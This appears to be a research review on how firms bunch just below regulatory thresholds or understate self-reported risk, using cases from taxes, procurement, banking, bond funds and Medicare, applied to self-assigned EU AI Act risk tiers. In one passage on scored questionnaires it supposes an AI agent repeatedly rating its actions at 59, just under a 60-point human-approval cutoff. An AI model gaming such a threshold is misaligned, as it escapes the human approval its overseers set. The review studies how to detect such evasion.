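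For underreporting, the number of avoiders is often easier to defend than the distance they moved. Blomquist and colleagues agree that a true spike at a kink proves that people respond. The curve has little influence on B when all the bunching is at a single value, such as 49 employees, because it predicts few cases there. It matters more when the bunching spreads over several bins, as in the example.

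### Round numbers and small samples

Almost 60% of the self-employed taxpayers in the Pakistani data reported income in whole thousands of rupees, and the tax brackets also began at round numbers. Some of the bunching at a bracket threshold would therefore occur even without the tax. Kleven and Waseem estimated how much by measuring bunching at equally round incomes where no bracket began, such as 250,000 rupees. They also analyzed taxpayers who did not report whole thousands separately, and still found substantial bunching below the notches.

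A threshold that moves provides a better test, because bunching that follows it is hard to explain as a preference for a particular number. The Danish top-tax threshold changed from year to year, and the spike moved with it. Lu, Wang and Xie (2026), in *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching*, studied a Chinese health insurance scheme that stopped paying for outpatient care above an annual cap, which rose from 600 to 800 yuan in 2012. They estimated that the marginal patient cut spending by 174 yuan to stay within the cap. When they ran the same procedure at the old cap of 600 after it had lapsed, the estimated cut was 1 yuan. They took the shape of the counterfactual from patients in a parallel scheme with much higher caps, rather than relying on a polynomial alone.

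The tax studies had millions of records, but a new regulatory threshold may affect only a few dozen firms. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (Huang, 2026) shows that the usual confidence intervals are unreliable when there are so few movers. If the sample contains no movers, the interval shrinks to the single value zero, as if the researcher had proved that nobody responds. When the expected number of movers is one, this happens in about 37% of samples, so an interval that should contain the true value in 95% of samples does so in at most 63%. Huang offers intervals that remain valid at a kink, though they can be very wide when there are few movers.

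### Firms that don't move, and thresholds that stay

Some firms stay above a threshold even though they would gain by moving below it, because they haven't noticed it or can't adjust. Economists call these obstacles frictions. Just above a tax notch is a range of incomes where people could work less and still take home more. Without frictions, nobody would stay in that range, so researchers use the share who do to measure frictions. Kleven and Waseem estimated that 50% to 80% of the self-employed and about 90% of the wage earners who would have been in the range without the notch were still there.

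If a share a of firms can't respond, dividing B by 1 − a gives the pile that would form without frictions. If a is 40% in the example, the corrected B is 500 and the distance is 5% instead of 3%. Since the cost formula uses the square of the distance, the estimated cost nearly triples, from €9,000 to €25,000 at an elasticity of 0.5. Kleven and Waseem treat this kind of correction as a lower bound, because firms further above the threshold gain less by moving and are more likely to stay put. Their upper bound is the point where the observed counts rejoin the curve, which is 6% above the threshold in the example.

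Frictions can also spread the bunching out around the threshold. In *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, Anagol, Davids and colleagues model people who can choose from only a few scattered opportunities, so they end up near a threshold instead of exactly on it. Firms face a similar limit when they can grow only by winning a large contract or opening a new branch.

A threshold that stays in place for years can also distort the number of firms at sizes far from it, where researchers fit the curve. A firm that held back last year starts this year smaller than it would have been, and it may hold back again. In the extreme case, every growing firm stops at the threshold, and researchers have no firms above it to fit a curve to.

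Marx (2024), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, solves this by following the same firms over time and comparing their growth. A firm at 95% of the threshold would cross it by growing 10%, while a firm at 60% would still be far below it. If growth of about 10% is rarer among firms at 95% than the pattern at other sizes would predict, the difference measures avoidance. Researchers can make this comparison for many growth rates and starting sizes at once, including sizes well away from the threshold. The method still assumes that growth patterns change smoothly with firm size, but researchers can test this at sizes where no threshold exists.

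Marx applied the method to US charities, which could file a shorter annual return if their income stayed below a threshold. Some charities slowed their growth as they approached it. Others disappeared from the data, probably because they filed late or not at all, and this effect was at least as large as the bunching. An ordinary bunching study would have missed it, because a charity that files nothing isn't counted among those just below the threshold. Providers that decide their AI systems were never in Annex III would likewise be missing from the EU database.

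### Real changes and false reports look alike

The 300 extra firms in the example may have turned customers away, which is a real response. They may have left sales off the form, which is misreporting, or booked them as a type of income that doesn't count towards the threshold, which is relabelling. The chart would look the same in each case. Honest error is a less likely explanation, since accidental miscounts wouldn't tend to cluster just below the threshold.

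To separate these explanations, researchers need a second source for the same quantity, preferably one the firm doesn't control. Kleven and Waseem compared the taxable income of Pakistani wage earners with the wages their employers had reported, and concluded that about two thirds of the response was real. Chetty and colleagues found a b of 0.68 for wages alone in Denmark, where employers also report wages and audits have found almost no evasion of tax on them. By contrast, Saez found bunching only among the self-employed, who report their own income, at the first threshold of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US benefit for low earners. A simple model of tax evasion could explain this pattern.

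Researchers can also use a different outcome, if it changes only when behaviour does. In the Chinese insurance study, clinics filed the claims directly, so patients had little chance to misreport the figures. Lu and colleagues also found that people who would have spent well past the cap made 6.7 outpatient visits a year, instead of the 15.7 they would otherwise have made. For a duty that starts at 50 employees, researchers could look at payroll tax records or electricity bills. If firms that report 49 employees use as much electricity as similar firms with 55, some of the firms reporting 49 are probably hiding staff.

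### AI tiers that rest on words

The standard bunching method suits only the few AI rules with a numerical trigger, such as the amount of training computation. Most AI tiers have no running variable. For example, a hiring tool can't be measured as 1% short of "preparatory" or 2% beyond it. Without a scale, there is no way to group cases into bins, fit a curve to neighbouring cases, or detect an excess of cases near the threshold. If 40% of providers claim the "preparatory" exemption, that could be the correct share or twice the correct share.

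Alosa describes a control-group design, in which researchers take the counterfactual shares from a period before the threshold existed or from a group that it doesn't affect. This variant doesn't need a scale, because the shares can be for categories instead of bins. If 20% of 1,000 comparable hiring tools would have fitted the exempt description before the duties began, and 35% claim to fit it afterwards, the excess is 150 tools. Some of those 150 may have actually changed to fit the description, so researchers still need a second source.

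A regulator could also create a running variable by replacing the description with a scored questionnaire. Suppose each answer carries points and a system counts as high-risk at 60 points or more. A surplus of systems scoring 57 to 59 would then be a warning sign. So would repeated ratings of 59 from an AI agent that needs human approval for any action it rates 60 or higher. Specific questions would also make relabelling harder. If one question is whether the software ranks people, a provider whose software does must say so or give an answer that an inspector can disprove.

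Scores are harder to analyse than incomes, however. If answers are worth 3 or 5 points, no system can score 4 or 7, while many combinations of answers add up to 30. The chart therefore has gaps and peaks even when everyone is honest, and a smooth polynomial would fit it badly. The regulator could get a better counterfactual by having some providers complete the form before it announces the cutoff, or by occasionally moving the cutoff to see whether the pile follows. It would also have to keep the individual answers, not just the totals, because changing a single answer might shift a system's score by ten points, too far from the threshold to show up as a pile there.

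## What studies of firms near regulatory thresholds have found

Researchers have found anything from no bunching just below a threshold to seven times the expected number of cases there. In some studies firms changed their operations, while in others they changed only the figures they reported.

### French firms that report 49 employees

French firms take on extra duties when they reach 50 employees, such as setting up a works council and sharing profits with staff. In tax returns, far more firms report 49 employees than 50. Economists have often taken this as a sign that the rules stop firms from growing. Several studies, including a 2016 one by Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, fitted detailed economic models to this pattern to estimate the effect of the rules.

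*Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) compares the headcounts that employers declare with headcounts from administrative records of all employees. The peak at 49 employees appears only in the declared figures. Many of the firms in the peak had misreported their size rather than stayed small.

In *Les entreprises sous-déclarent-elles leur effectif*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) found that whether a firm followed the rules on worker representation and profit-sharing depended on its declared headcount, not its real one. Firms could therefore escape these duties by underreporting their staff. Inspectors had too few means of checking, and understating staff in a tax document carried no substantial penalty. They also found signs that the threshold has only limited effects on firms' performance and growth, so earlier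 estimates of its cost that assumed full compliance are probably too high.

### Companies that changed their finances

Several US stock market rules depend on a company's public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022) collected the floats that listed companies reported from 1994 to 2018 and found bunching below three thresholds. For each threshold, they estimated the size of the largest company that would move below it and the cost of the duties that apply above it, after subtracting any benefit to the company, such as cheaper capital.

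| Threshold | What companies below it avoid | Marginal mover's float without the threshold | Net cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | Fuller disclosure | $27 million | $26,000 |
| $75 million | An outside audit of internal controls, and earlier filing deadlines | $95 million | $122,000 |
| $700 million, for newly listed companies | Both kinds of duty and some others | $838 million | $710,000 |

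The present value of each of these costs is less than 1% of the marginal company's value. The study's best-known figure, a cost of 4.1% of market value for the median listed company, is an extrapolation. Ewens and colleagues scaled their estimates to a company with a float of $102 million, using evidence that compliance costs fall by only about 0.4% when float falls by 1%. For the combined duties in the last row, this gives $293,000 a year. At a discount rate of 7%, the present value is about $4.2 million, or 4.1% of the float. The figure estimates the rules' cost to a typical company, not how many companies avoid them.

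The companies lowered their float mostly by paying out more to shareholders and replacing the equity with debt. They also released more bad news in the quarter when float is measured. Float did fall, but the business that the rules were meant to supervise stayed the same. Ewens and colleagues found no change in investment, total assets or the share of stock that insiders held.

Dharmapala (2016), in *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation*, studied the $75 million threshold separately. From 2003, when companies could first react to the threshold, to 2015, they filed 257 more reports just below it than the 1,334 expected, an excess of 19%. There was no excess in the ten years before. Dharmapala put the net cost at $4 million to $6 million in present value, two or three times the value of the $122,000 a year in the table, which is worth about $1.7 million at a 7% discount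 rate. The two studies also disagree about real effects, since companies in Dharmapala's data that repeatedly reported just below the threshold seemed to invest less.

Some of the bunching came from companies reclassifying their shares. Dharmapala describes a 2016 study by Feng Gao that compared reported floats with a benchmark calculated from financial and ownership data. Companies that expected higher compliance costs classified more of their shares as insider-owned, which reduced the float without any change in ownership.

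Companies tend to report higher costs when asked directly. In surveys, those with floats between $75 million and $250 million reported a median cost of $510,000 a year for the internal-control rules, about four times the estimate from bunching. Part of the gap arises because the bunching estimate is net of benefits, but companies that want lighter rules also have a reason to exaggerate. Cost estimates from industry surveys about the AI Act may be too high for the same reason.

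### Public buyers who estimate their own contracts

Public bodies in Colombia have to estimate a contract's value before they choose how to award it. They use an open tender by default above one threshold and can use a quick small-purchase procedure below another, which is a tenth as high. Because they make the estimate themselves, this is probably the closest match to self-assigned AI tiers among these studies.

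Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, analysed about 512,000 purchases from 2015 to 2026. They found 49,631 more purchases than expected just below the small-purchase threshold, or 86% of all purchases within 5% below it. Just below the tender threshold, the excess was 3,157 purchases, or 63%.

Both thresholds depend on the buyer's budget and move every January with the minimum wage, so a preference for round numbers can't explain much of the bunching. The bunching moved with the threshold each year, and there was none at the previous year's threshold. Consulting contracts, which go through the same procedure whatever they cost, showed no excess below the tender threshold. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found similar bunching in Chile, where the small excess below one threshold disappeared after a 2024 reform abolished that threshold.

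It is harder to tell whether the buyers bought less or just recorded lower estimates. Colombian law lets them enlarge a contract by up to half after awarding it, and 46.2% of the purchases bunched below the tender threshold ended up above it. Some of the estimates were probably too low from the start, but much of the growth might have happened anyway, because contracts often grow after the award. Of the bunched contracts, 48.9% grew, compared with 44.1% of those just above the threshold and about 39% of ordinary contracts of the same value.

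Slightly lowering estimates can't explain all of the excess purchases below the small-purchase threshold. The shortage of purchases between the threshold and one and a half times its value was only 31% of that excess. The rest must have come from other sources, such as larger purchases that buyers split up or purchases that would otherwise have used another procedure. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño looked for splitting and found only a little.

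The easier procedure also brought less competition. Purchases bunched below the tender threshold averaged 3.5 bidders and a discount of 4.6% on the estimated value, compared with 7.0 bidders and 8.7% for those just above it. The bunched purchases had about as many bidders as ordinary ones of the same value, which suggests that the procedure itself caused most of the difference.

### Thresholds that hold back growth

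US charities could file a shorter annual return if their receipts were below $100,000. Marx (2012), in *Regulatory Hurdles and Growth of Charitable Organizations*, estimated that the average charity near this threshold cut its reported income by $600 to $1,000 to stay below it. By official estimates, the full return took about 100 hours longer to prepare, which is $1,300 of work at $13 an hour, the lowest pay researchers had estimated for preparers.

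Some charities only moved income from one year to another. But the share that grew past the threshold stayed lower for a decade or more, which suggests that others limited their actual growth. Charities that had filed the full return the year before made no effort to get back below the threshold. Much of the burden therefore seems to come from learning the form and setting up the records for the first time.

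From 1973 to 2009, Finnish firms with more than €50,500 of capital depreciation a year paid a payroll tax rate about 2.5 percentage points higher than other firms. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026), in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, found 18% fewer firms above the threshold than there would have been without it, and the shortage extended to firms at more than eight times the threshold. The affected firms had about 10% less employment, capital and value added. Ordinary bunching studies can miss most of an effect like this because it builds up from year to year.

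### Thresholds for stricter tax inspection

In 2002 the US tax authority, the IRS, gave its division for larger businesses responsibility for corporations with at least $10 million in assets. *Corporate Taxpayer Responses to Size-Based Enforcement and Disclosure Thresholds* (DeBacker, Towery and Adhikari, 2025) found no bunching of companies just below this threshold in 2002 and 2003, or below the earlier $5 million threshold. Companies didn't seem to keep their reported assets down to avoid the stricter division, even though the audit rate was already 7.5 percentage points higher just above $10 million than just below it.

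In 2004 the gap in audit rates widened, averaging 13.7 percentage points over that year and the next. Corporations above the threshold also had to file a detailed new form. Companies began to bunch below the threshold, and those near it reported about $0.5 million, or 5%, less in assets. The bunching disappeared when the gap shrank to about 4 points in 2009, although the form was still required.

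S corporations, whose owners pay the tax on their profits, had to file the same form starting in 2006, but the IRS rarely audited them. They showed no significant bunching in the first two years and a small amount in the next two. This suggests that companies bunched to avoid audits and that the extra paperwork mattered much less.

Companies probably did reduce their assets rather than hide them. If they had hidden assets, their profits would have looked unusually high relative to the assets they reported, and DeBacker and colleagues found no sign of this. But they estimate that an audit cost a company about $6,700 in time and $50,000 in extra tax. A 10-percentage-point rise in the chance of an audit therefore raised a company's expected cost by about $5,670, which seems a weak reason to hold $500,000 less in assets. Companies may fear audits more than the average cost would justify, or the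 $500,000 estimate may be too high.

Studies of similar thresholds abroad have had mixed results. Miguel Almunia and David Lopez-Rodriguez found in 2018 that Spanish firms cut their reported revenue by €0.3 million to €0.5 million to stay below €6 million, where the tax authority's large-taxpayer unit takes over. In Jamaica, Sandria Tennant and Marlon Tracey found no bunching below a similar threshold of 500 million Jamaican dollars in sales. DeBacker and colleagues suggest that the difference in audit rates across the threshold may have been larger in Spain. Firms can lower their reported revenue by selling less or by underreporting, and either also lowers their tax bill, so responses to these thresholds are harder to interpret than responses to one based on assets.

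### Duties that firms didn't try to avoid

From 2011, small Norwegian firms could go without an auditor if their revenue was no more than 5 million kroner and they stayed within limits on assets and staff. In *Adults in the room?*, Lyngstadås and Mauritzen (2023) looked at the revenues of 2,866 firms before and after the change and found no bunching at the threshold.

Firms saved little by avoiding an audit. Norwegian reports put the cost for a small firm at about 14,000 to 20,000 kroner a year, or at most 0.4% of revenue for a firm at the threshold. Many firms also seem to have wanted an audit, perhaps to reassure lenders. The study's sample sizes imply that firms kept their auditor about 60% of the time when they could have dropped it. However, Lyngstadås and Mauritzen judged the absence of bunching from a chart, without estimating a counterfactual distribution, and a small excess of firms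 just below the threshold would be hard to see in a sample of this size.

Researchers may also be drawn to thresholds where a spike is already visible, which would make strong responses look more common than they are. In *The Costs of Firm Growth*, Miglino and Roma reduced this problem by applying one method to all the main size thresholds for Italian firms in 2022. They found a 29% excess of firms below the €65,000 revenue limit for a flat tax on the self-employed, and estimated that losing the flat tax costs about 10% of value added. The excess was only 2% to 4% at the thresholds for simplified bookkeeping, and there was none at the revenue and asset thresholds where companies have to publish fuller accounts. Duties to report on the workforce and to hire disabled workers also had negligible estimated costs.

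The result for fuller accounts may understate avoidance. A company has to publish them only if it exceeds two of three size limits for two years in a row. Companies can therefore avoid the requirement in several ways, which means fewer will gather just below any one limit. Some small positive results may be noise. Just below the revenue threshold at which companies must appoint a board of auditors, the excess of companies was 1.3%. When Miglino and Roma ran the same test at thousands of other revenue levels, most with no rule attached, they found an excess at least that large at nearly 30% of them.

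### Firms that choose the stricter tier

UK firms must register for value-added tax (VAT) once their turnover passes a threshold, which was £85,000 in 2019. In *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*, Liu, Lockwood and colleagues (2019) used 3.4 million company records from 2004 to 2015 and found clear bunching below the threshold. But on average 43% of the firms below it had registered anyway. Almost half of those registered below the threshold in the first year were still in that position three years later, so most had probably not registered by mistake or after one unusually good year.

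A firm registered for VAT can reclaim the VAT on its purchases, and its business customers can reclaim the VAT it charges them, but consumers can't. Firms with high input costs and mostly business customers are therefore more likely to register before they have to. Among the firms least likely to volunteer, bunching was stronger for those that sold mainly to consumers and spent little on inputs. Liu and colleagues found some signs that part of the bunching came from unreported sales.

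### What the large responses have in common

The percentages from different studies aren't directly comparable. The Colombian ones are shares of the purchases observed below each threshold, while the Italian ones are relative to the number expected. The table shows them all relative to the number expected, but the width of the band below the threshold still varies.

| Threshold | Excess over the expected number | Estimated size or cost of the response | Real or on paper |
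|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian small purchases | About 620% | Not estimated | Unclear, probably both |
| Colombian tenders | About 170% | Not estimated | Unclear, probably both |
| French labour rules, 50 employees | Large peak at 49 | Little effect on growth | On paper |
| Italian flat tax, €65,000 revenue | 29% | 10% of value added | Unclear |
| US public float, $75 million | 19% | $122,000 a year, or $4–6 million in total | Mostly real, but financial |
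| US charities, $100,000 receipts | Clear | $600 to $1,000 of income | Both |
| Spanish tax unit, €6 million revenue | Clear | €0.3–0.5 million of revenue | Unclear |
| UK VAT | Clear, but spread out | Not estimated | Partly on paper |
| US corporate assets, $10 million, 2004–05 | Clear | $0.5 million of assets | Probably real |
| US corporate assets, $10 million, 2002–03 | None | None | No response |
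| Norwegian audits, 5 million kroner revenue | None visible | None | No response |
| Italian fuller accounts | None | Negligible | No response |

A larger jump in cost at a threshold should produce more bunching, but most of these studies can't test this because they infer the cost from the bunching. The Italian flat tax is estimated to be the most expensive rule largely because so many firms bunch below its threshold. The IRS study is better evidence because DeBacker and colleagues took audit rates from separate records and found that bunching rose and fell with them.

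Responses also seem larger when the number is easy to change. A Colombian buyer only has to write a lower estimate, and a listed company can borrow money and pay it out to shareholders. Staff numbers are harder to adjust, and in France it was the declared number that changed.

Third-party records limit misreporting only if someone uses them. France had records of every employee, but in practice the labour rules depended on the employer's own figure. No such record could exist for the Colombian estimates, because nobody knows the final price of a contract before the work begins.

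Penalties for false figures discourage misreporting, and the French firms faced almost no such penalties. But closer inspection above a threshold gives firms a reason to stay below it, as the US corporations did. A regulator that inspects the high tier heavily and ignores the low one therefore gives firms an extra reason to choose the low tier.

The higher tier can also bring benefits that offset its cost, as with VAT registration and perhaps Norwegian audits. These are rough patterns from about a dozen thresholds that differ in several ways at once.

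### What carries over to AI tiers

The exemption from the AI Act's high-risk tier has most of the features associated with a large response by firms to a threshold. Many duties start at once, the provider writes the description that decides the tier, and no outside register records what the system does. As in France, a provider's duties will in practice depend on the tier it declares unless an authority checks it. Customers who insist on full compliance are the main pressure against avoiding the high-risk tier. If AI vendors resemble UK firms, those that sell to large organisations will often accept that tier, while those that sell to consumers or small firms will more often avoid it.

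The Colombian results also suggest that public agencies may underreport to avoid oversight. The buyers had no profit at stake, but they still avoided the more demanding procedure when they controlled the estimate. US federal agencies have similar control over the tiers of their own AI systems.

The percentages in these studies can't be applied directly to AI oversight tiers. The Colombian figure of 86% covers only purchases in a narrow band below the threshold, and the two excesses together are about 10% of purchases in the sample. When a tier depends on a description, a provider may be able to redescribe a system that is nowhere near the boundary, so the share of wrong classifications could be lower or much higher than 10%. AI rules based on training compute are a closer match to the rules in these studies. None of the studies covers AI agents, which don't pay for compliance themselves.

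The charity study suggests that companies with no existing high-risk products are the most likely to underreport. They would save the most by doing so if most of the cost of the high tier comes from setting up a quality system and technical files for the first time.

Firms can also avoid a rule by acting before it starts. Colombia bans most direct contracting, in which the buyer simply picks a supplier, for about four months before a presidential election. In the last two weeks before the ban, public bodies signed about three times as many direct contracts as in the same weeks of years without an election. The AI Act creates a similar deadline by sparing most systems already on the market on 2 December 2027. Firms could legally avoid the high tier by rushing to release systems that autumn, and a count of false exemptions wouldn't include those systems.

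A tier can also become wrong after the provider has chosen it. Colombian buyers chose a procedure based on an estimate and often enlarged the contract later. Similarly, an update could add ranking to an exempt AI tool. To catch this, an authority would have to compare the current product with its registered purpose some time after launch, since the tier would have been correct at registration.

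## Studies that check self-reported risk against independent measures

Bunching appears only where a rule depends on a number, but most AI tiers are set by a judgement about risk. Banks, investment funds and health insurers also report their own judgements of risk to the bodies that regulate, rate or pay them, and researchers have compared those judgements with later events or outside data. These studies are the closest available comparison to self-assigned AI tiers. A bank that estimates how likely its borrowers are to default, for example, knows more about them than its regulator does, chooses the method, and saves money if the estimate is low.

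The main difference is that loans default often enough to test the estimates, while a hiring tool that its provider wrongly calls exempt might treat applicants unfairly for years without anyone counting the cases.

A low estimate can also have innocent causes. The bank may have been unlucky, used a poor model, or lent to different kinds of borrowers than the banks it is compared with.

### Banks that estimate their own trading losses

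Regulators require banks to fund part of their assets with equity capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Riskier assets require more capital. Large banks calculate the requirement for their trading from their own estimate of value-at-risk, a loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. The requirement is normally at least three times the ten-day estimate, so a lower estimate immediately frees capital.

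Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected the value-at-risk estimates of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. They counted exceptions, the days when a bank lost more than its estimate. Losses should exceed an accurate estimate on 1% of trading days, which is 0.63 exceptions on average in a quarter of about 63 trading days. This holds however much risk the bank takes, because a bank that doubles its bets should also double its estimate.

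The banks overstated their risk in calm years and understated it during the financial crisis. They averaged 0.09 exceptions per quarter from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 after that. The average over the whole period was 0.54, which looks like honest reporting because the overstatement and understatement offset each other.

The crisis surprised everyone, so Begley and colleagues compared each bank's exceptions with its own average and with those of other banks in the same quarter. This rules out lasting differences in skill between banks, and shocks that hit all of them equally, as explanations. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter. Under some simplifying assumptions, this means the bank understated its risk by about 20%.

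This doesn't rule out that some banks' models got worse just as their equity fell. The researchers tested that possibility using the penalty rule, under which a bank faces no penalty for up to four exceptions in a year. From the fifth, supervisors examine its model more closely and raise the multiplier, which reaches four at ten exceptions. A bank that already expects to have at least five exceptions has less to lose from another one, but its model shouldn't suddenly be worse than that of a bank just below that threshold.

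Banks with four to eight exceptions in the previous three quarters averaged 2.38 in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. The gap was about as large when the researchers kept only banks near the four-exception cutoff. However, only 24 of the 445 observations were in the higher group, and a bank with a bad model would tend to have many exceptions in both periods, so the test supports the strategic explanation but doesn't settle it.

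Banks may be able to report low risk without saying anything false. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* that a bank's simulation method and the amount of past data it uses systematically affect the risk it reports. Banks with little equity chose less conservative methods. This is closer to relabelling than to misreporting, since the bank describes the same trades with a more convenient model.

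### Estimates that count and estimates that don't

German banks provided a better test. From 2007, they could use their own estimates of a borrower's probability of default to set the capital they needed for a loan, but supervisors first had to approve the models one portfolio at a time. For several years, the same bank therefore reported estimates that determined the capital requirement for some loans but had no effect on it for others.

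*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied the 45 banks that chose this system, using the central bank's loan records from 2008 to 2012. It compared estimates for firms that had borrowed from two of these banks, where the estimate counted at one bank but not at the other. For the same firm in the same year, the estimates that counted were 22% to 29% lower than those that didn't. Differences between borrowers can't explain the gap, because both banks were predicting the same event. A firm that defaults on one loan is normally treated as in default on all of them.

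The actual defaults showed which estimates were wrong.

| | Estimate affects capital | Estimate has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed about €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%.

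The order in which portfolios moved to the new system could have distorted the comparison. But the models that supervisors approved first were better at telling risky borrowers from safe ones, which should have made the estimates used under the new system more accurate.

The winner's curse is a harder objection. Suppose several banks estimate a firm's risk honestly and the most optimistic one makes the loan. The recorded estimates will then be too low, even though no bank deliberately lowered them. Consistent with this, banks didn't cut their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new system, and the bias came mainly from new loans. In 2009, banks underestimated risk by 0.8 percentage points more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before.

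Interest rates suggest that the banks knew some loans were riskier than they reported. A bank that honestly thought a firm was safe should have charged it less, but the banks charged more on the loans they reported as less risky, even for the same firm in the same year. Behn and colleagues had to infer these rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample. They accept that the winner's curse may explain some of the bias, but think the banks knew about the rest.

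The supervisors had approved the models but missed the problem. They had hundreds of models to check and examined each one separately, so each had too few defaults to prove an error. They also couldn't see the interest rates. A bank that suddenly lowered its estimates for old loans would have attracted attention, but for new loans supervisors had no earlier estimates to compare. AI authorities may likewise find it easier to question a provider that moves an existing product to a lower tier than one that places a new product there from the start.

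### Banks that rate the same loan differently

Several banks often share one large loan, and each gives US regulators its own estimate of the borrower's probability of default. *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared 15 banks' estimates from 2010 to 2013 with the median estimate for each loan. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it.

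Much of this may be honest disagreement. A study published by the Federal Reserve Board also found large differences in the default probabilities estimated by nine US banks, but only a few banks deviated consistently in one direction. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues found that banks disagreed more about larger loans and when more banks took part.

Plosser and Santos found that banks with less capital reported lower risk estimates, a pattern that honest disagreement wouldn't normally produce. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimates were about 0.07 percentage points lower, or a tenth of the 0.70% that banks assigned to a typical loan. Across a whole portfolio, the gap between banks with low and high capital could reach one percentage point, enough to change the capital required for a typical loan by about a third.

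The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, which rules out the explanation that banks with little capital are permanently bolder. It was even stronger among new loans where the bank was the lead lender and so had less freedom to choose. This is evidence against the explanation that banks with little capital join only the loans they consider unusually safe.

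They also compared the estimates with the interest rates that lead banks set. Estimates from banks with little capital explained less of the variation in rates, which suggests that these banks left some of what they knew about their borrowers out of their reports. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), reports the same conclusions.

This design can't show which banks were right, because the median comes only from other banks with similar incentives. If all 15 understated the risk equally, the comparison would not detect it. The German study uses actual defaults instead.

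### Bond funds that report their own credit quality

Riskier bonds usually pay more, so a bond fund looks better if investors compare it with safer funds. Morningstar, a company that rates funds, asks each bond fund what share of its assets is in each credit grade, from AAA for the safest bonds down to "junk". It uses the answers to label the fund's credit quality high, medium or low. US funds must also file a list of every bond they hold with the Securities and Exchange Commission, so outsiders can check the answers.

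Chen, Cohen and Gurun (2021), in *Don't Take Their Word for It*, looked up the credit ratings of those bonds and recalculated the labels. As many as 31.4% of the funds with a high or medium label in 2018 should have had a riskier one. Under their baseline assumptions, the figure is lower, about 24% of bond funds since 2017. Very few errors made a fund look riskier than it was.

The misclassified funds earned about 0.03 percentage points more per month than other funds with the same label, but this advantage disappeared when Chen and colleagues compared them with funds that held similar bonds. The misclassified funds also charged higher fees, averaged 0.38 more Morningstar stars, and were about 12% more likely to attract new money.

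Morningstar rejected the study after a draft appeared in 2019. The Journalist's Resource reported that Morningstar called the claim that funds misreport their credit quality a "leap in logic". One of its two main arguments, according to PLANADVISER's *Is Bond Fund Misclassification a Serious Problem?*, was that the researchers had confused the credit label with the separate categories within which Morningstar awards stars. In reply, Chen and colleagues compared funds within the same category and still found the difference in stars.

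Morningstar's other argument concerned bonds that no agency has rated. Its formula treats them like B-rated bonds, which are junk, but Morningstar gave the example of a fund whose unrated bonds were not of low quality. The treatment matters because funds' holdings showed that an average of 6.5% of their assets were unrated. Funds reported an average of only 1.7%, so managers seem to have placed many unrated bonds in a rated class.

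Chen and colleagues tested whether the discrepancy could be an honest difference in method, since a manager may have good grounds for considering an unrated bond safe. The results held when they dropped every fund with any unrated bonds. They also found that unrated corporate bonds lasting six to ten years paid 7.1% when issued, close to the 7.7% on junk bonds and far from the 3.8% on medium-grade ones. And the misclassified funds did worst when the junk bond market crashed, which is hard to explain if they held mostly safe bonds.

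The evidence that the labels were too favourable is therefore strong, but the evidence of intent is weaker. Differences between fund companies explained about a fifth of the variation in misclassification, which could reflect either a deliberate policy or an in-house method that managers applied without much thought.

As with the French headcounts, an independent record didn't prevent the problem. Morningstar began calculating the shares from funds' actual holdings in 2017, but in March 2020 it was still basing its labels on the survey.

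### Insurers that gain from reporting higher risk

In all these cases the low estimate was the profitable one, so general optimism could explain some of the bias. US health insurance allows a test of this, because there the high estimate can be the profitable one. Medicare, the public insurance for older people, pays private plans more for sicker patients, as measured by the diagnoses the plans submit. Traditional Medicare pays most doctors for each service, so they have less reason to record every diagnosis.

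*Upcoding* (2020), by Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton, compares how private and traditional Medicare record illness by looking at the average risk score of everyone on Medicare in a county. Comparing the two groups of patients directly would be misleading, since healthier people may prefer private plans. If private and traditional Medicare record illness in the same way, the county average shouldn't change when people move from one to the other. If private plans record 6% more illness, it should rise by about 0.6% when a tenth of the county's patients switch to them.

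The county averages rose, and Geruso and Layton estimated that the same person gets a risk score 6% to 16% higher in a private plan than in traditional Medicare. The increase came a year after people switched. This delay is expected because Medicare calculates each year's scores from the previous year's diagnoses. A sudden change in people's health would be unlikely to show the same delay.

This rules out selection, but it doesn't show that the diagnoses were false. Private plans may record real illnesses that traditional Medicare misses, for instance by sending nurses to patients' homes. Even if the plans' records were accurate, the government would still overpay, because it set the payments using the less complete records of traditional Medicare. For AI tiers, the useful finding is that reported risk rose when higher risk paid better, which optimism can't explain.

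### Platforms that count their own users

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, relies on a self-reported number to assign its strictest tier. Platforms count their own average monthly EU users and must publish the figure every six months. The Commission can designate a platform as "very large" if it has at least 45 million users. The platform then has to assess the risks it creates, pay for independent audits and contribute to the cost of supervision.

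The messaging service Telegram reported about 41 million users in February 2024, 9% below the threshold of 45 million. In August it said only that it had significantly fewer than 45 million. The Commission said it was checking Telegram's figures with its own methods.

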